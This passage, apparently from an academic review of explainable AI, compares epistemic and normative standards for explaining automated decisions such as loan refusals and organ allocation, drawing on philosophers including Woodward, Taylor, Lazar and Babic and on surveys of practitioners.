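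Another defence compares black boxes with human experts. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites research in which experts' attention did not match the reasoning they reported. People still accept expert judgment because it is reliable, and Oh argues that they can accept post-hoc explanations on similar grounds. But the comparison supports trust in an expert's judgment more than trust in the expert's account of it, since a doctor may diagnose well and misreport how. Oh addresses this by requiring "bounded factivity", which means truth within limits that the explainer states openly and tests. Oh also excludes methods that do no better than chance.

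Fleisher's answer defeats the objection in the form he gives it, since a different calculation and some inaccuracy do not in themselves prevent understanding. But it gives an applicant no assurance about the particular explanation they receive. Fleisher admits that LIME and SHAP may identify different features as most important to the same decision, and that successful uses may be relatively rare. Fleisher (2023), in *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, calls such disagreement one of the biggest problems for these methods. He also says that users of post-hoc explanations are in roughly the same position as scientists, who can understand the evolution of bats only through models. A bank is in a better position because it can run its credit model on any input, so it has little excuse for giving applicants an idealisation it has not checked.

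### What a person should be able to do with an explanation

Fleisher requires people to be able to use an explanation, but says little about how to measure this. The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account gives a more exact requirement: the person should know how the output would change if the inputs changed. Buijsman applies it to AI. An explanation in Woodward's sense contains a generalisation linking some variable X to the output Y, and a statement of the value x that X actually has. It must meet three conditions:

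- The explanation, and the description of what it explains, are true or approximately true.
- The generalisation gives the actual output y when someone sets X to x.
- For at least one other value x′, the generalisation correctly gives a different output y′.

Suppose the bank says that, with everything else unchanged, it would refuse this applicant at any income below £45,000 and accept them at any income above it. If true, this statement meets the conditions when combined with the applicant's income of £30,000. The applicant can also use it to work out what would happen at £40,000 or £60,000. The usual counterfactual statement gives one alternative case, and Buijsman points out that it provides no generalisation over a range of cases.

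On Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, explanations are better when they let people derive many facts from few patterns. Newton's laws are the standard example, because the same equations cover falling objects and planets. Kitcher calls such a pattern an argument pattern. It consists of sentences with blanks, instructions for filling them, and a specification of which sentences are premises and what follows from them. A bank's pattern might be "We refuse any applicant whose D is above L". If D is debt as a share of income and L is 45%, the pattern accounts for a large group of refusals. If D is the number of recent defaults and L is one, it accounts for another. The local rules that current tools produce cover few cases, so they unify little. Buijsman suggests looking for patterns that hold across several algorithms, or that connect a model's outputs with theories in the field where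 people use it.

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, judge an explanation by the mental model its recipient forms, a hypothesis about how the system came to behave as it did. The explanation succeeds if this mental model is coherent, meaning that further observations of the system do not contradict it. They compare this to a child's belief that a ball still exists under a cup, which the child confirms by lifting the cup. Their definition leaves out correctness because people can rarely prove that an explanation of a complex system is correct. Instead, someone sets an "empirical budget" for finding contradictions, and an explanation that survives a sufficient search counts as correct enough. If a contradiction turns up, the person revises the mental model and asks again, so explanation becomes a series of questions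 and answers.

Their approach also accounts for some misunderstandings. Suppose a program classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and an attribution method highlights "Mexican". One reader may think the program responded to a nationality and expect "Indian" to have a similar effect. Another may think it responded to a type of food and expect the same of "fish". The highlighting doesn't show what the program represents or what the contrasting case would be, so readers supply both themselves. An applicant who sees "recent defaults" at the top of a list may similarly assume one default would have been acceptable.

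Jacovi and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of coherence. A simulatability test can show that a person's mental model is wrong when they mispredict the final decision, but it may not show where the error is.

### Whether understanding requires truth

Woodward's conditions require at least approximate truth, while the definition based on coherence does not mention it. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that the field should aim for understanding because understanding can tolerate some falsehood, whereas explanation as philosophers traditionally define it cannot. He describes two ways to relax the truth requirement. "Moderate factivists" say that only the central claims must be true. Catherine Elgin goes further and allows that a model may be "true enough" for a purpose even if it is literally false. A subway map, for instance,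 can distort distances and tunnel routes and still be useful, but not if it shows the wrong stations or connections.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives an opposing example. Someone who thinks vandals burned down their house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burned down. Páez answers with the example of an engineer who investigates a collapsed bridge using Newtonian physics, which is strictly false. The engineer can surely still understand the collapse.

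The two examples involve different kinds of error. Newtonian physics is slightly inaccurate about the forces in a bridge, but it can still lead the engineer to the part that failed. The homeowner is wrong about the cause. An engineer who blamed the wrong girder would be making the homeowner's kind of error, whatever theory of physics they used. Páez's example therefore supports the moderate view that an explanation can be inexact but must be right about what made the difference. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) requires explanations of scientific problems to be "truthconducive and fact-sensitive". An idealisation that has passed a test like Sullivan's could meet that requirement.

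Páez is stricter about how much a person must know. Someone who has only heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming cannot say how a huge volcanic eruption would affect temperatures, because that requires some understanding of the atmosphere as a whole. Páez infers that understanding one decision requires some understanding of the model behind it, and that changing a few inputs to see what happens gives only weak generalisations. He has a point about unfamiliar cases, where a pattern found in a few trials may fail. But a question about a single case, such as whether £35,000 would have been enough, needs only one trial.

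### Two explanations of one refusal

The main difficulty for the epistemic standard is that false information can fit a person's beliefs as well as true information does. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and started a new job eight months ago. The applicant believes that banks dislike both low incomes and new jobs. The bank could tell the applicant that the income was too low and £40,000 would have been enough, or that the job was too recent and two years in it would have been enough. Both explanations are simple, give the applicant a target and fit everything the applicant knows. Only the second is true, because the bank's model rejects everyone who has been in their job for less than two years and accepts everyone else, whatever their income.

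If integration meant only agreement with existing beliefs, it could not distinguish between the two explanations. Fleisher suggests that explanations should make people's beliefs about a model more coherent, and here both do. His full account excludes the false explanation because that explanation contains no information about a causal pattern in this model. But his three signs of idealisation do not reveal this. The false explanation shows all three, since it simplifies, treats job length as irrelevant, and focuses on a single factor. Fleisher's account needs a check such as Sullivan's elimination test to detect the error. If the bank replaces the applicant's eight months in the job with a typical five years, the model approves the loan, so the false explanation has left out something that mattered. If the bank replaces the applicant's income with a typical income, the model still refuses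 the loan, as the true explanation implies.

Woodward's account separates them by definition, since the false generalisation wrongly predicts approval at £40,000. It requires someone who can carry out the intervention. The bank can do so by changing only the income entry. The applicant cannot do it by changing jobs, because a new job also resets the time in employment, and Woodward requires that an intervention on income affect the output only through income.

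Kitcher's account has nothing to choose between while there is only one refusal to derive. It needs more cases, such as these 1,000 invented applications:

| Income | Time in job | Applications | Model's decision | Decision derived from the income explanation | Decision derived from the job explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below £40,000 | Under two years | 300 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
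| Below £40,000 | Two years or more | 200 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| £40,000 or more | Under two years | 150 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| £40,000 or more | Two years or more | 350 | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The income pattern yields the right decision in 650 cases and the job pattern in all 1,000, so the job pattern unifies more.

For Jacovi and colleagues, both explanations succeed until somebody observes a contradiction, so the outcome depends on how many cases the budget allows someone to check. With these figures, a random application has a 35% chance of contradicting the income explanation, and the chance that the explanation survives five applications is 0.65⁵, or about 12%. But suppose low earners in the bank's records nearly always have new jobs, so that the two explanations disagree in only 1% of applications. The income explanation, which is false, would then survive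 five random cases 95% of the time, and it would take about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of exposing it. It would also be hard to reject on Kitcher's account, because its pattern would yield 99% of the decisions.

Testing the model on deliberately chosen inputs is much more efficient. Running it once with an income of £40,000 and eight months in the job shows that the false explanation is wrong, however closely the two features are correlated in the records. Jacovi and colleagues recommend this kind of interactive questioning. On the moderate view that Páez describes, the explanation also fails because its central claim is untrue, but the view provides no way to discover this. Applying each account therefore requires evidence about the model's behaviour that the applicant does not have. A bank could provide it by letting applicants try other inputs, or by giving an independent auditor access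 to the model.

Trials of this kind can establish only behavioural faithfulness. An engineer who wanted to change the model would also need to know whether the explanation correctly describes the model's internal steps, but the applicant doesn't need to know that to decide when to reapply.

### Understanding an unjust decision

A true explanation of a model may still leave a person with false beliefs about the world. A doctor might conclude from the pneumonia model, for example, that asthma protects people. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that making the model more reliable and the explanation more faithful cannot remove this danger, because a model can be reliable and its explanation faithful even if the model doesn't reach its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes. They accept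 that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which researchers must then support with outside evidence, such as theory or experiments.

A person may also understand a decision completely and have good reason to object to it. Suppose the bank refuses a woman who returned to work eight months ago after several years of caring for her children. She knows the two-year rule, can predict what the model will do with any application, and will never see an output that contradicts her view of the model. She understands the refusal by every account in this section, but she may still think it unjust to treat her as a bad risk because she looked after her children.

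Fleisher recognises a separate kind of explanation, which he calls normative, that gives the moral reasons for treating someone in a certain way. He argues that it must be true and that the person must be in a position to understand it. He adds that understanding a decision can reveal that there is no good moral reason for it. Knowing the rule helps the woman in this way, because it tells her what to challenge. But a bank can meet both conditions by stating a bad rule truthfully and clearly, and the consideration that led to the refusal may not justify it. Jacovi and colleagues expressly leave aside why a system's behaviour is correct. To judge whether eight months in a job is a good enough reason to refuse her, the woman and the bank need a standard for lending decisions, which they cannot get from a description of the model.

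## Judging an explanation by whether it justifies the decision

The woman understands that the bank refused her because she had spent only eight months in her job. She may still think the bank owes her more, such as a good reason for the two-year rule, a way to challenge it, or the name of somebody who will answer for it. On a normative standard, an explanation is good if it helps give people what a decision-maker owes them. A true and perfectly clear explanation can fail this standard, and some philosophers think a decision-maker can meet it without explaining how the decision came about.

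### What the moral case for explanations requires

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, derives what an explanation must contain from people's reasons for wanting one. She relies on two modest claims rather than a full theory of explanation. The first is that an explanation has to suit its context, which depends on what people hope to gain from it. They may want to check whether a decision was fair, to keep some control over their own lives, or to find out whether a system harms society more widely. The second is that people can explain an event, at least in part, by identifying a difference maker, a factor without which the event would not have happened.

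These aims call for different amounts of detail. Someone who wants a mortgage next time needs a difference maker they can act on, such as their lack of a long loan history. Telling them that the system avoids credit risk and rated their application as risky would be true but useless. Someone checking for fairness also needs to know why loan history counts. It may count because it is a sign of responsible borrowing, or only because people with long loan histories tend to be well off. The difference maker is the same in both cases, but in the second the lender may be entrenching inequality. Taylor concludes that some aims require a reason explanation, which gives an agent's own motivations for acting.

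This is a problem for the idea of a right to explanation. Taylor argues that a moral case for access amounts to a right only if it is strong enough to justify the burden of providing that access. She sees three obstacles. Difference makers may not be reliably available for complex systems. Asking a machine for its reasons may make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained on you. And institutions would have to accept far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced.

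The first obstacle is smaller than it looks if the bank can run its own model, because changing one input at a time will reveal many difference makers, however complex the model is. The second is more serious. Taylor allows that a system may have, by proxy, the reasons of the company that uses it, but companies often keep these secret. The bank may also have no reason for counting loan history in particular, because the training procedure gave it a weight without anyone choosing it. Even so, the bank could check whether loan history still predicts default among applicants who are equally well off. If it does not, loan history was only standing in for wealth. A person concerned about fairness could use that finding without attributing a motive to the model.

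Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, she thinks people can object to it without first finding the cause inside an opaque model. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think. Outcomes are good evidence of unfairness and social harm, but they are much less useful to a refused applicant, who cannot work out what to change by reading a table of refusal rates. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well outcomes serve each aim. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) also reject a general right to explanation as often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, though they accept that explanations sometimes serve important normative functions.

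### What the powerful owe to the public

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defends the demand for explanation by asking to whom decision-makers owe it. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. For power to be acceptable, it must be used for good ends, through proper procedures (procedural legitimacy), and by people who have a right to it (proper authority). On his view, that right comes from the community's authorisation. He argues that the last two conditions cannot be met in secret. People cannot hold officials to rules if they cannot tell whether the officials follow them, and authorising someone to act in secret is like consenting to something without knowing what it is.

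Lazar infers a publicity requirement, which is that members of the community must be able to determine whether the powerful meet both conditions. The powerful therefore owe explanations mainly to the community, and only partly to the person a decision affects. An institution does not have to explain every decision, but it must be able to explain its decision system when asked, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow. If a public explanation would allow people to game the system, the institution can explain it to the public's representatives instead.

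Citizens would need to know which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed a result, and who authorised its use. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an Australian government system that sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. A class action revealed that the system relied on averaging people's income, a rule the government was not entitled to apply. Averaging treats someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second as if they had earned $1,000 every fortnight, so they would seem to have claimed too much while out of work.

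People can discover a fault like this without tracing a neural network's calculations, and Lazar thinks institutions can already provide most of the explanations he has in mind. Taylor's worry about the reasons of machines applies less to Lazar's argument, because Lazar is mostly asking about the rules and choices of people. It still applies in part, since Lazar also wants to know whether a system responds to features that matter for the decision.

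Lazar's argument is stronger for a benefits agency than for a bank, because a public agency acts in the community's name, while most private companies act only with its permission. He holds that a company must still show that it has permission to exercise its power, but that the standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to it. The woman with the new job would need another argument to show that her bank owes anyone an account of the two-year rule.

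### Justifiability in place of explainability

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think that people affected by automated decisions have a right to a justification, and that a right to an explanation matters much less. They draw on a distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move an agent to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood, and donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His wish to find out explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

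Babic and colleagues repeat the objection that post-hoc methods such as LIME only rationalise an output. They conclude that these methods are meant to give motivating reasons, the ones that actually led to a decision, but do not. The methods also fail to give normative reasons, the ones that would justify it, because an automatic approximation does not reliably track moral considerations. Babic and colleagues would rather have people give normative reasons openly. They still favour readable models for critical decisions, but doubt that developers can build them for images, text or detailed health records.

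They give two medical examples. In the first, based on research at Stanford University, a neural network uses health records to predict whether a patient will die within three to twelve months. Describing how the network calculated its prediction does not help to answer the important question of whether doctors should give patients this information at all. In the second, a system allocates donated organs. People want to know whether the resulting distribution is morally satisfactory, which again requires moral reasons. They say that an explanation of the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it ethically in either case.

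They dispute the idea that trust depends on understanding with the example of paracetamol, which, like London's aspirin, people trust although nobody fully knows how it works. They add that this trust depends partly on institutions that people believe protect patients. Lazar's answer to such examples is that researchers can verify a drug's effects in trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients usually want the same thing. He thinks these conditions are often missing when institutions use AI to exercise power. Lending lacks at least two of them, because the bank cannot verify that its refusals were correct and its interests differ from the applicants'.

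Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent system for allocating organs to show that understanding does not guarantee trust either. The system weighs the right factors properly, except that it cuts the chance of a fair allocation by a tenth for anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood this system would trust it less. The example proves the point, but it also gives people a reason to want transparency. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 patients drive red sports cars, and that patients otherwise have a 40% chance of a kidney. The rule would reduce the expected number of transplants among the 50 from 20 to 18, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An auditor would probably never test for an effect of driving a red sports car, but anyone who read the rule would see it. Babic and colleagues accept that understanding a system can be enough to make people distrust it.

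They call a system justifiable if there is a "sufficiently acceptable ethical justification" for how it distributes expected benefits and harms. They share part of the reliabilist view, adding that people can trust a model without understanding it if it is both justifiable and reliable. They leave open which moral theory to use and whether to judge the process or the outcome. They illustrate the idea with a queue of 100 patients waiting for kidneys. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. One of the Black patients, Tom, is number 57. His place seems hard to justify by need, likely benefit or equal treatment.

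Babic and colleagues accept that someone might try to justify this order if coin flips had settled it, because everyone would have faced the same random process. But a fair random process would divide the patients this way only about once in 10²⁹ queues, so the result would be strong evidence that something else caused it. Anyone who justifies a decision by the process behind it needs a true account of that process, and to that extent needs an explanation.

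The same is true of their example of a flu outbreak, in which a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. They say the rule may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but may well not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses more illness in Black patients. To find out which is true, the hospital has to learn why the difference arose, and it could do so by following up the patients it turned away, without looking inside any model.

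They compare their approach to the work of appeal judges, who assess the reasons a trial judge gave without asking what really moved the judge. They note one exception, which is evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. Discrimination can require a similar exception. Suppose a loan officer refuses someone because of their ethnic origin, but writes that their debts exceed 45% of their income. The debts may be that high, and the limit may be sensible. If the officer lends to other people with the same debts, the stated reason is still a pretext, but a reviewer can't discover this without comparing the officer's other decisions or finding out what moved the officer in this one.

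Lazar objects to relying on what he calls mere justification for a more general reason. It shows whether a decision was good, but not how the powerful reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. In his view, people have grounds to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator simply because he is a dictator. He adds that people may need an explanation most when a decision was unjustified. If the two-year rule is a bad one, for example, the bank would have no good justification to offer the applicant, but she would still need to know about the rule to challenge it.

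Babic and colleagues think that people may have a right to a justification when a decision allocates something scarce, such as medical care, and that in less serious cases people could apply for one. They think it would be pointless to justify each prediction in high-speed financial trading. Having to give a justification limits a decision-maker's power, because others can then ask whether the stated reason is a good one. It can also show respect for a person who loses out, even if it doesn't change the outcome.

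### Publishing a system's goal and its results

Babic and colleagues say little about what an organisation should publish. An earlier proposal is more definite. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, suggest explaining an algorithm as one would explain a chair, by what its makers designed it to do. The number of legs makes sense once a person knows that the chair has to be stable. For an algorithm, the organisation would publish three things:

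- **Value transparency:** the goal, and where necessary why it is valuable and for whom.
- **Translation transparency:** how the designers turned the goal into something a computer can measure.
- **Performance transparency:** how well the system achieves the goal, and the tests and data behind that claim.

A bank might say that it wants to limit its losses from bad loans, that it counts three missed payments within two years as a default, and how often its model is wrong for men and for women. The public could argue about each of these. For instance, this definition of default treats a borrower who caught up after an illness the same as one who never repaid anything.

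Loi and colleagues think counterfactual explanations fail to inform people who are judging a system from an impartial standpoint. The £45,000 statement leaves open whether income should count at all. It also concerns a single decision, whereas many morally important features of a system, such as how its errors fall on different groups, appear only over a large number of decisions. A counterfactual can also make a system look worse than it is. If a rejected applicant would have got the loan had they been of another race, that suggests discrimination, but the designers may have included race to make error rates more equal between groups.

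They conclude that if a model pursues a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree, and the organisation uses it consistently, then all the resulting decisions are justified, including those that rest on wrong predictions. The argument borrows John Rawls's idea of procedural justice. Suppose a bank refuses 100 applicants who each have a 30% risk of default. About 70 of them would have repaid, but the bank cannot tell which. By this argument, the bank has wronged none of the applicants as long as its goal and threshold are acceptable.

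That seems right for errors that nobody could have avoided. It does not cover Buchholz's applicant Anne, whose bank swapped two digits when it recorded her salary. The bank misapplied its procedure in her case, and she could not have learned this from anything it had published about its goals and error rates. Loi and colleagues do not claim that their proposal meets every aim of explainable AI. A bank that adopted the proposal would still have to let Anne see her file so that she could find the error.

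### Whether explanation methods reveal a model's reasons

If Babic and colleagues are right that post-hoc methods do not supply motivating reasons, these methods cannot meet Taylor's demand for reason explanations. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, is more optimistic. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, a person playing against a chess computer benefits from assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli claims only that something in the interpretation of a machine can play the part that beliefs play in the interpretation of a person, not that machines literally have beliefs.

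In a network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, the generalisations it has learned play that part. One might be that offenders over 21 whose offence scores above 8 for seriousness are high-risk. An observer who knew a few such generalisations could predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence scored 7 would be rated low-risk. A prisoner who knew that the network linked their Hispanic heritage to criminality could contest the rating on that basis alone.

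Zerilli argues that a brief explanation that allows reliable predictions is often good enough for assessing a decision, even if it does not describe the model's real calculations. He cites an experiment in which LIME showed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. He describes the classifier as believing that snow indicates a wolf. Snow is not a property of wolves, so anyone can see that the classification was unjustified. The claim is limited because the explanation only enables people who already know a field's standards, such as those of prudent lending, to judge the decision by them. Zerilli also accepts that they may need a deeper explanation when a model relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of.

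Part of Zerilli's case is that people already accept such explanations from one another. When a council bans tall buildings, people need to know only the two or three considerations that persuaded most of the councillors, not what happened in their brains. He thinks machines doing the work of officials should, other things being equal, meet the same standard. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects this comparison on the grounds that human decision-making and AI are not equally opaque.

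Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies to Zerilli by dividing philosophical views of reason explanation into two families and arguing that explainable AI methods fit neither. In the first family, reasons are causes or dispositions in the agent. But having a reason involves taking something to count in favour of an act, and it is unclear how a black box's internal states could amount to that. In the second, a reason explanation shows a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's own perspective. The decision-maker must have recognisable concerns, and whoever gives the explanation must be able to say accurately why the decision-maker thought the consideration a good one. Graff finds that black boxes and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions. Graff would treat what the methods produce as another type of explanation,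 such as a causal one, and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much of the system and rely on it too heavily.

The dispute makes little difference in the case of the wolves and huskies, because the causal statement "the output depended on the snow" is enough to discredit the classifier. Zerilli concedes that an explanation that didn't mention beliefs would work just as well if it were equally brief and predictive. The dispute matters when someone asks why a factor should count. A loan applicant can ask an officer why eight months in a job is too short, and the officer may answer or reconsider. Someone who thinks LIME gives the model's reasons may expect a similar answer, but the model's weights contain nothing about whether eight months ought to count. Only the people who use the model can address that, so Graff has the stronger argument about what these methods provide.

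Zerilli's test of reliable prediction is useful whichever of them is right. SHAP did badly on a test of this kind in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues.

### Coming to terms with a decision

People may also want an explanation to help them accept what has happened to them. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, use the term "hermeneutic harm" for the emotional and psychological pain of being unable, over a long period, to make sense of an event in one's life. They draw on psychological research according to which people compare what happened with their general expectations of the world. If the two clash, people revise either their view of the event or their expectations. Hermeneutic harm occurs when neither revision resolves the clash. It is additional to any harm from the event itself, and it can result from a system that works exactly as its designers intended.

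One of their cases concerns a small-business owner whose loan application looks strong. An AI system rejects it, and the bank sends her a huge data file that she cannot read. At a meeting, the bank's technical staff list many of the model's features and some of its weights, but they cannot say how particular facts about her business affected the result, so she still does not understand the refusal. In another version, a bank manager meets her, goes through the application in detail, answers her objections respectfully and suggests other sources of credit. She still does not get the loan, and she may think the criteria unfair, but she can make sense of the refusal.

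Neither justification nor non-discrimination covers what she gained. The manager may not have convinced her that the decision was right, and the first bank may have treated every group equally. Rebera and colleagues think better explanation methods could help, for example by comparing her application with one that would have succeeded, but they doubt an AI system could convey the respect the manager showed. An explanation may also not help when an event violates a basic expectation. In another of their scenarios, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian because braking in time would have caused a pile-up. The pedestrian can fully understand the calculation and still find it intolerable to have been part of it.

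These scenarios are invented and establish only that AI can cause such harm, which is all Rebera and colleagues claim. Their real examples concern people who lacked information about crimes. Relatives of murder victims were frustrated when the justice system kept details from them, and the daughter of a man murdered under apartheid told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that her family wanted to forgive but did not know whom. A refused loan could plausibly have a milder effect of the same kind, but these examples are not evidence of how often it does.

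Helping people to accept a decision can also work against their interests. Rebera and colleagues say that the truth of an account is secondary when people are making sense of an event, provided the account is coherent and fits their other beliefs. A charming manager with a false story might therefore help the business owner make sense of the decision as well as an honest one would, and she might drop a complaint that she would have won. Babic and colleagues reject justifications whose only purpose is to placate people. For the same reason, a bank should not judge its explanations by how few customers complain.

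### Cases that divide the two standards

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of their postcode. The applicant's debts are also 50% of their income, above the 45% limit in the bank's published policy, but the model did not use this figure. If the bank says the debts were too high, it gives a good reason for refusing the loan but misleads the applicant about why the model refused it. They may spend a year paying off debt and then be refused again because they still live at the same address. They will also not think of challenging the use of postcodes, even if the postcode is a proxy for ethnic origin.

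The table compares this case with three others. For each case, the second column applies the epistemic standard, and the last two columns apply different parts of the normative standard.

| What the bank says | Does the applicant understand the refusal? | Has the bank justified the refusal? | Can the applicant use it to challenge the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses everyone with under two years in a job (true) | Yes | No, if the rule is unfair | Yes |
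| The applicant's debts are too high (true, but the model did not use them) | No | Yes, if a good reason is enough | No |
| The system has a certain goal and certain error rates (true) | No | Yes, if the goal and the rates are acceptable | Only by challenging the whole system |
| A comforting story about bad luck (false) | No | No | No |

Applying the normative standard to the first two cases gives conflicting results. The two-year rule is a poor justification for the decision but an excellent basis for challenging it. The remark about debts is a good justification but a poor basis for a challenge. "Normative function" therefore covers several purposes, and an explanation may serve one well and another badly.

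The two standards have largely the same requirements for contesting a decision. A person can challenge the basis of a decision only if they have a roughly true idea of what it was, which the epistemic standard also requires. Under Fleisher's theory of understanding, the true rule would therefore count as a success. The standards differ when the aim is to show that a decision was acceptable, because a good reason can support a refusal even if it played no part in the decision. Babic and colleagues are right that an explanation cannot show that a decision was acceptable. They are less convincing when they treat explanation as dispensable, because people who receive only justifications have no protection against pretexts.

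Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, offer a definition that might accommodate both standards. A system is explainable to the extent that a given explainer can give a given audience information that lets them draw the inferences they need for the purpose at hand. Without an audience and a purpose, it makes no sense to call one system more explainable than another. A man may say he understands his fridge, meaning that he can keep food fresh in it, and when it breaks he may say just as truthfully that he does not understand it. Similarly, the two-year rule explains the refusal well to a woman who wants to reapply, but badly if she wants to know why the bank thinks the rule is fair.

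Nyrup and Robinson's main example is a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness. It was 88% accurate on new data, and it correctly predicted the recovery of seven out of eight patients whom doctors had scored below the legal threshold for withdrawing life support. They imagine relatives who ask why such a system predicts that a patient will not recover. If the relatives believe in astrology, and the explanation is only meant to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, then information about the stars would count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but they reply that coherence is rarely the only purpose, and that offering relatives nothing else would be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative. Their objection to astrology is therefore an ethical one about what doctors should try to achieve.

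This approach clears up disputes in which people have different purposes in mind without realising it. A bank that calls its model explainable because engineers can debug it need not disagree with a customer who calls it inexplicable. But if the bank thinks customers need to know only what to aim for next time, and the customer wants grounds for a complaint, the definition does not settle which of them is right. Nyrup and Robinson say openly that their framework is neutral about which purposes matter. It still helps by moving the conflict from the meaning of "explainable" to what the bank should enable its customers to do, which people can argue about directly.

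The definition also omits part of the normative standard. It measures an explanation by the inferences people can draw from it, but the business owner valued the manager's respect as well as the information. It also leaves out whether a person accepts responsibility. A customer may infer from an organisation chart that the head of lending approved the two-year rule, and still have nobody who will answer for it.

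It then matters a great deal who chooses the purpose. In Nyrup and Robinson's framework, the purpose comes from the conversation in which somebody claims that a system is explainable, not from the wishes of the audience. A bank could therefore make the claim true by picking an easy purpose, much as it could satisfy a mathematical definition by picking an expert user. Where public power is at stake, Lazar's argument suggests that the community that authorises a system should decide what its members must be able to find out about it.

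## Surveys and experiments with people

If an explanation has to suit a purpose, it matters why people ask for one. Researchers have studied this by reviewing published papers and interviewing people who build models. They have also run experiments to test whether explanations achieve what people hope they will.

### Claims that explanations make systems fairer

Writers on AI ethics often mention explainability and fairness together. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that addressed explainability also discussed fairness. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists fairness as a benefit of explanation methods, on the grounds that they can uncover bias and so ensure fair decisions for everyone.

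In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) examined claims about these benefits in 175 scientific articles. They searched databases for work published since 2016, narrowed 1,003 records to 122 articles, and found the rest by following citations. They distinguish formal fairness, meaning that a model meets a mathematical criterion such as equal error rates, from perceived fairness, meaning how fair people think the model is. They sorted the claims into seven types and raised objections to each.

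| Claim about explanations | A main objection |
|---|---|
| They help to achieve fairness in general | Ideas of fairness conflict, and a transparent model can still be unfair |
| They let people report whether a model is formally fair | A model can ignore sex or race and still produce unequal outcomes |
| They let people find the sources of formal unfairness | The analysis assumes a definition of discrimination that authors seldom defend |
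| They let people reduce formal unfairness | Making a model ignore sex or race can harm the disadvantaged group |
| They help people judge whether a model is fair | A company can give a misleading explanation |
| They make people see a model as fairer | People may come to see an unfair model as fair |
| They let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common methods do not give them the information they need |

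The second claim is the most relevant to a bank. Many articles treat a low attribution for sex or race as evidence that a model treats groups equally, but a model can still treat them differently through proxies such as postcodes. If two groups have different average credit scores, a bank that wanted equal approval rates might have to consider group membership. The attribution for ethnic origin therefore doesn't show whether approval rates are equal. Anyone with the decisions can compare the rates directly, and Deck and colleagues note that this requires no explanation method.

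Deck and colleagues conclude that many of the claims are vague, lack a stated moral reason for the kind of fairness pursued, or overstate what the methods can do. They also cite Langer and colleagues' earlier review of over 100 publications on the goals of explainable AI, only some of which backed their claims with empirical evidence. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) criticises an earlier survey for not mentioning that post-hoc methods cannot reliably certify a model as fair from its inputs and outputs alone.

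All this supports Krishnan's suspicion that people ask for explanations when they want fairness, often without saying what kind of fairness. It doesn't show how common this is, because Deck and colleagues selected only articles that discuss both explanations and fairness.

### What practitioners want explanations for

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly 50 people from about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. They hoped the tools would help them find out why a model performed badly, notice when new data differed from the training data, pass internal audits, and give customers reasons for decisions.

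The other 30 or so described what their organisations were already doing. The explanations usually went to the engineers who built the models. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples, of which five were for engineers and the other three were for loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators. None was meant for the people the decisions affected. Even a set of counterfactual explanations, the kind that Wachter and colleagues designed for people in the applicant's position, went to engineers working on a healthcare model.

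The organisations had practical reasons for not showing explanations to outsiders. The explanations often contradicted what experts in the field believed, partly because models had learned correlations with no causal basis. An engineer can treat such a contradiction as a sign that the model needs work, but a customer would only see a strange explanation. Some explanations also took too long to compute or risked exposing private data. In some organisations, explainability had become a formality, and one scientist said it was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups".

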